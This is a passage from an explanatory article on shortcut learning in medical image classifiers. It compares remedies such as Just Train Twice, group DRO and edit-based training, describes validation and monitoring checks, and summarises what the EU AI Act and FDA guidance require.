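| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

*Just Train Twice* still needs group labels to choose its settings. They are hard to do without because the first model's errors show which films it got wrong, but not which cue will fail at hospital C. In the two-hospital example, with disease rates of 80% and 20%, suppose the first model learns the marker rule and each of its 200 errors then counts four times. The marker rule scores 50% on the reweighted films and the lung rule 80%, so the second model should learn the lung rule. But if the first model learns the lung rule, the same procedure leaves the lung rule at 50% and the marker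 rule at 80%, so the second model learns the shortcut.

The first model can also fit the training data so closely that it leaves few errors to find, as *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) removed the group labels from tuning as well, and *Just Train Twice* then did substantially worse than ordinary training on records of heart patients. Their own method looks for directions in the network's features along which low-confidence examples concentrate, and corrects the model only along those directions. Without group labels, it had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. It beat ordinary training by 0.9 and 6.1 points on the two sets of hospital records.

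Labelling only some groups can harm the ones left out. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that there is always at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either ordinary training was already the best solution for the remaining groups, or group DRO could return a solution that does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. They stress that this does not mean every omitted group suffers.

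### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. One of their datasets, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background and an object near the car. When Alavi ran *Just Train Twice* on it, the method closed the accuracy gap due to the background but widened the one due to the object to 16.4 points.

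Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model, in which a feature that is right with probability p adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the score for the correct label when it is right and subtracts the same amount when it is wrong. Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time, the background 85% and a watermark 95%, which gives them weights of 2.2, 1.7 and 2.9. In a picture where only the watermark misleads, the total is 2.2 + 1.7 − 2.9 = 1.0, so the model is right. If developers remove the model's reliance on the background, which had been partly offsetting the watermark, the total becomes 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 and the model is wrong.

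In this linear model, removing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, although accuracy can fall for some groups. The same pattern appeared in experiments with bird photographs. Making a network ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where the watermark was the only misleading cue fell from 97.3% to 93.5%.

Alavi trained networks to ignore a cue by using edited pictures, in which a program had changed the cue but not the label. With exact edits, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 94.0%, above the 92.2% for last-layer retraining in the same comparison. Exact edits were possible only because researchers had made the Waterbirds pictures by combining separate images of birds and backgrounds. With edits from an image generator, accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary training, and on CelebA the generated edits did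 not help. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background.

The validator, the program that checks the edits, can also make mistakes. When 5% of the accepted edits swapped in the wrong kind of bird but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% for a network trained to ignore the background but not the watermark. These results come from a preprint whose author discloses that AI tools helped draft the proofs and design the experiments, so the findings need independent confirmation.

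In the same comparison, a method called ShortcutProbe partly succeeded without group labels. Using only ordinary class labels for validation, it reached 85.6% on Waterbirds, 88.5% on UrbanCars and 82.4% on CelebA, but it did no better than ordinary training on two harder sets of computer-generated dog pictures.

### Fair comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight alternatives in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), using seven image collections, each drawn from several sources. They trained on all but one source, tested on the one left out, and gave every method the same number of tuning attempts. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. When they chose settings using data from the training sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen sources and the best alternative 67.2%. Invariant risk minimization averaged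 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%.

On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization had a clear advantage over ordinary training only when researchers chose settings using data from the test source, which a developer would not have before deployment. It then scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. With settings chosen on the training sources, it scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%.

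These results are consistent with the large gains on Waterbirds. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz grouped the data by source rather than by combination of label and cue, and they measured average accuracy. Group DRO seems to work well when someone has correctly identified the cue, but knowing only each picture's source is much less useful.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested remedies with little data and very strong spurious correlations, which were also present in the validation set. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered examples to the training data. Bender helped develop this method, so the test was not fully independent.

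Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain group labels automatically by clustering attribution maps, the approach that exposed the photo credit on the horse pictures. This worked poorly when features were complex or groups were very unequal in size. Choosing settings was also unreliable, because the validation sets contained so few exceptions. With ten exceptions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 13 points, so the setting that looks best may do so only by chance.

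### Checks before and after release

Since no remedy guarantees that a model is free of shortcuts, developers still have to test the result. A stress test can do this before any hospital uses the model, but it covers only the behaviours its designers chose. Alavi derives a limit on what such tests can certify. Leaving out the margins for sampling error, and assuming that the validator does not favour particular kinds of picture, the error rate after a shift is at most

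ordinary error rate + r / (1 − d),

where r is the highest share of accepted edits of any one type that change the model's answer, and d is an upper estimate of the share of accepted edits that damaged the picture. If a model is wrong on 5% of ordinary films, r is 4% and d is 20%, the limit is 10%. It applies only to shifts that the tested edits can produce. A cue that nobody thought to edit could cause a much larger loss.

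Local validation tests the finished model on labelled examples from the site that plans to use it. At hospital C, 100 films would be enough to tell the marker rule's 50% from the lung rule's 80%. However, a model can do well on average and still fail on a group of patients for whom errors are dangerous. If 90% of the hospital's past patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, a network that detects the tube would find 90% of the cases but miss every untreated patient. A test with 50 cases would include only about five untreated patients, and the hospital would have to score them separately to notice the failure.

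In a silent trial, the model runs on new patients as they arrive, but staff do not see its answers. This tests the model under conditions that a stored dataset may leave out, such as current scanners, missing records, failed uploads and the present disease rate. It would also expose a model that depends on results from blood tests doctors have not yet ordered when it makes its prediction. A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the model's answers or detect changes that happen after the trial ends.

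Monitoring after release can catch those later changes, but patients may be harmed first. Suppose hospital C had skipped the earlier checks and installed the marker rule. If ten ill patients arrive each day and diagnoses take two weeks to confirm, the model will miss 140 of them before the hospital can check its first answer. Some errors may never appear in the records. If doctors order further tests only for patients the model flags, an ill patient it clears may go undiagnosed, and the hospital will count the model's answer as correct.

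Some warning signs can be detected without knowing patients' diagnoses. If C bought a scanner that printed A's marker, the share of films the model labels "pneumonia" would immediately jump from 0% to 100%. But if the developer responds by retraining the model, the new version may rely on a different cue, so the earlier tests have to be repeated.

### What the European and American rules require

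The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Article 10 requires suppliers to examine their datasets for gaps and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as the system's purpose requires, take account of the setting where people will use it. For the pneumonia model, these rules come close to requiring an audit that would find the hospital markers, but they do not require a test of whether the model uses them.

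Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and suppliers must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum score and does not require a test at a site that supplied no training data. The Act also requires suppliers to keep technical documentation of the model (Article 11) and to monitor it after release (Article 72).

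An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommended that applicants describe their data and model, report test results for relevant groups of patients, and explain how they will monitor performance. Such guidance is not legally binding.

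The FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans, which allow a company to make specified changes to an authorised device without a new application for each one. Its guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Retraining can produce a model with different shortcuts, which the protocol may miss if it only checks the overall score and doesn't repeat the tests for individual cues.

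| Text | Inspection of data | Description of model | Test results | Evidence after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No | No | Yes, as stated accuracy | Consistent performance required; monitoring is in Article 72 |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Yes | Yes | Yes, including patient groups | Monitoring plan |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | For data used in updates | Description of planned changes | Test methods and pass marks for updates | Plans for monitoring updates |

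### Review on paper or evidence from every site

A company can meet many of these requirements with documents it prepares itself, and even a complete set can give false assurance. The file on the pneumonia model could truthfully describe the films from A and B and the network's architecture, and report an accuracy of 80%. Results by age and sex would probably not expose the marker rule, because the failure appears only in results split by hospital and diagnosis. If hospital C skips its own test because the model was approved, the review has made matters worse. This risk is realistic, since the AUC of Epic's sepsis model in Michigan was well below the range the company had reported.

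The objection to requiring evidence from every site is that it would delay useful systems, especially where the disease is rare. A hospital needs roughly 200 confirmed cases to estimate, to within about 5.5 percentage points, the share of ill patients that a model catches. Finding that many cases would take about 600 films at the pneumonia rate in the Mount Sinai films and 20,000 at the rate in the Indiana films. A small clinic might never collect enough, and its patients would go without a system that could have helped them. The evidence would also go out of date whenever the clinic changed its scanner.

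Regulators could reduce this delay by letting approval go ahead and requiring each site to run a check suited to its size. Large hospitals could run a silent trial. A clinic with few cases could paste another hospital's marker onto 50 of its own films and count how many of the model's answers change, which requires no diagnoses. The clinic would need to know which cue to test, and could learn this from the data inspection that regulators already have the formal power to require.
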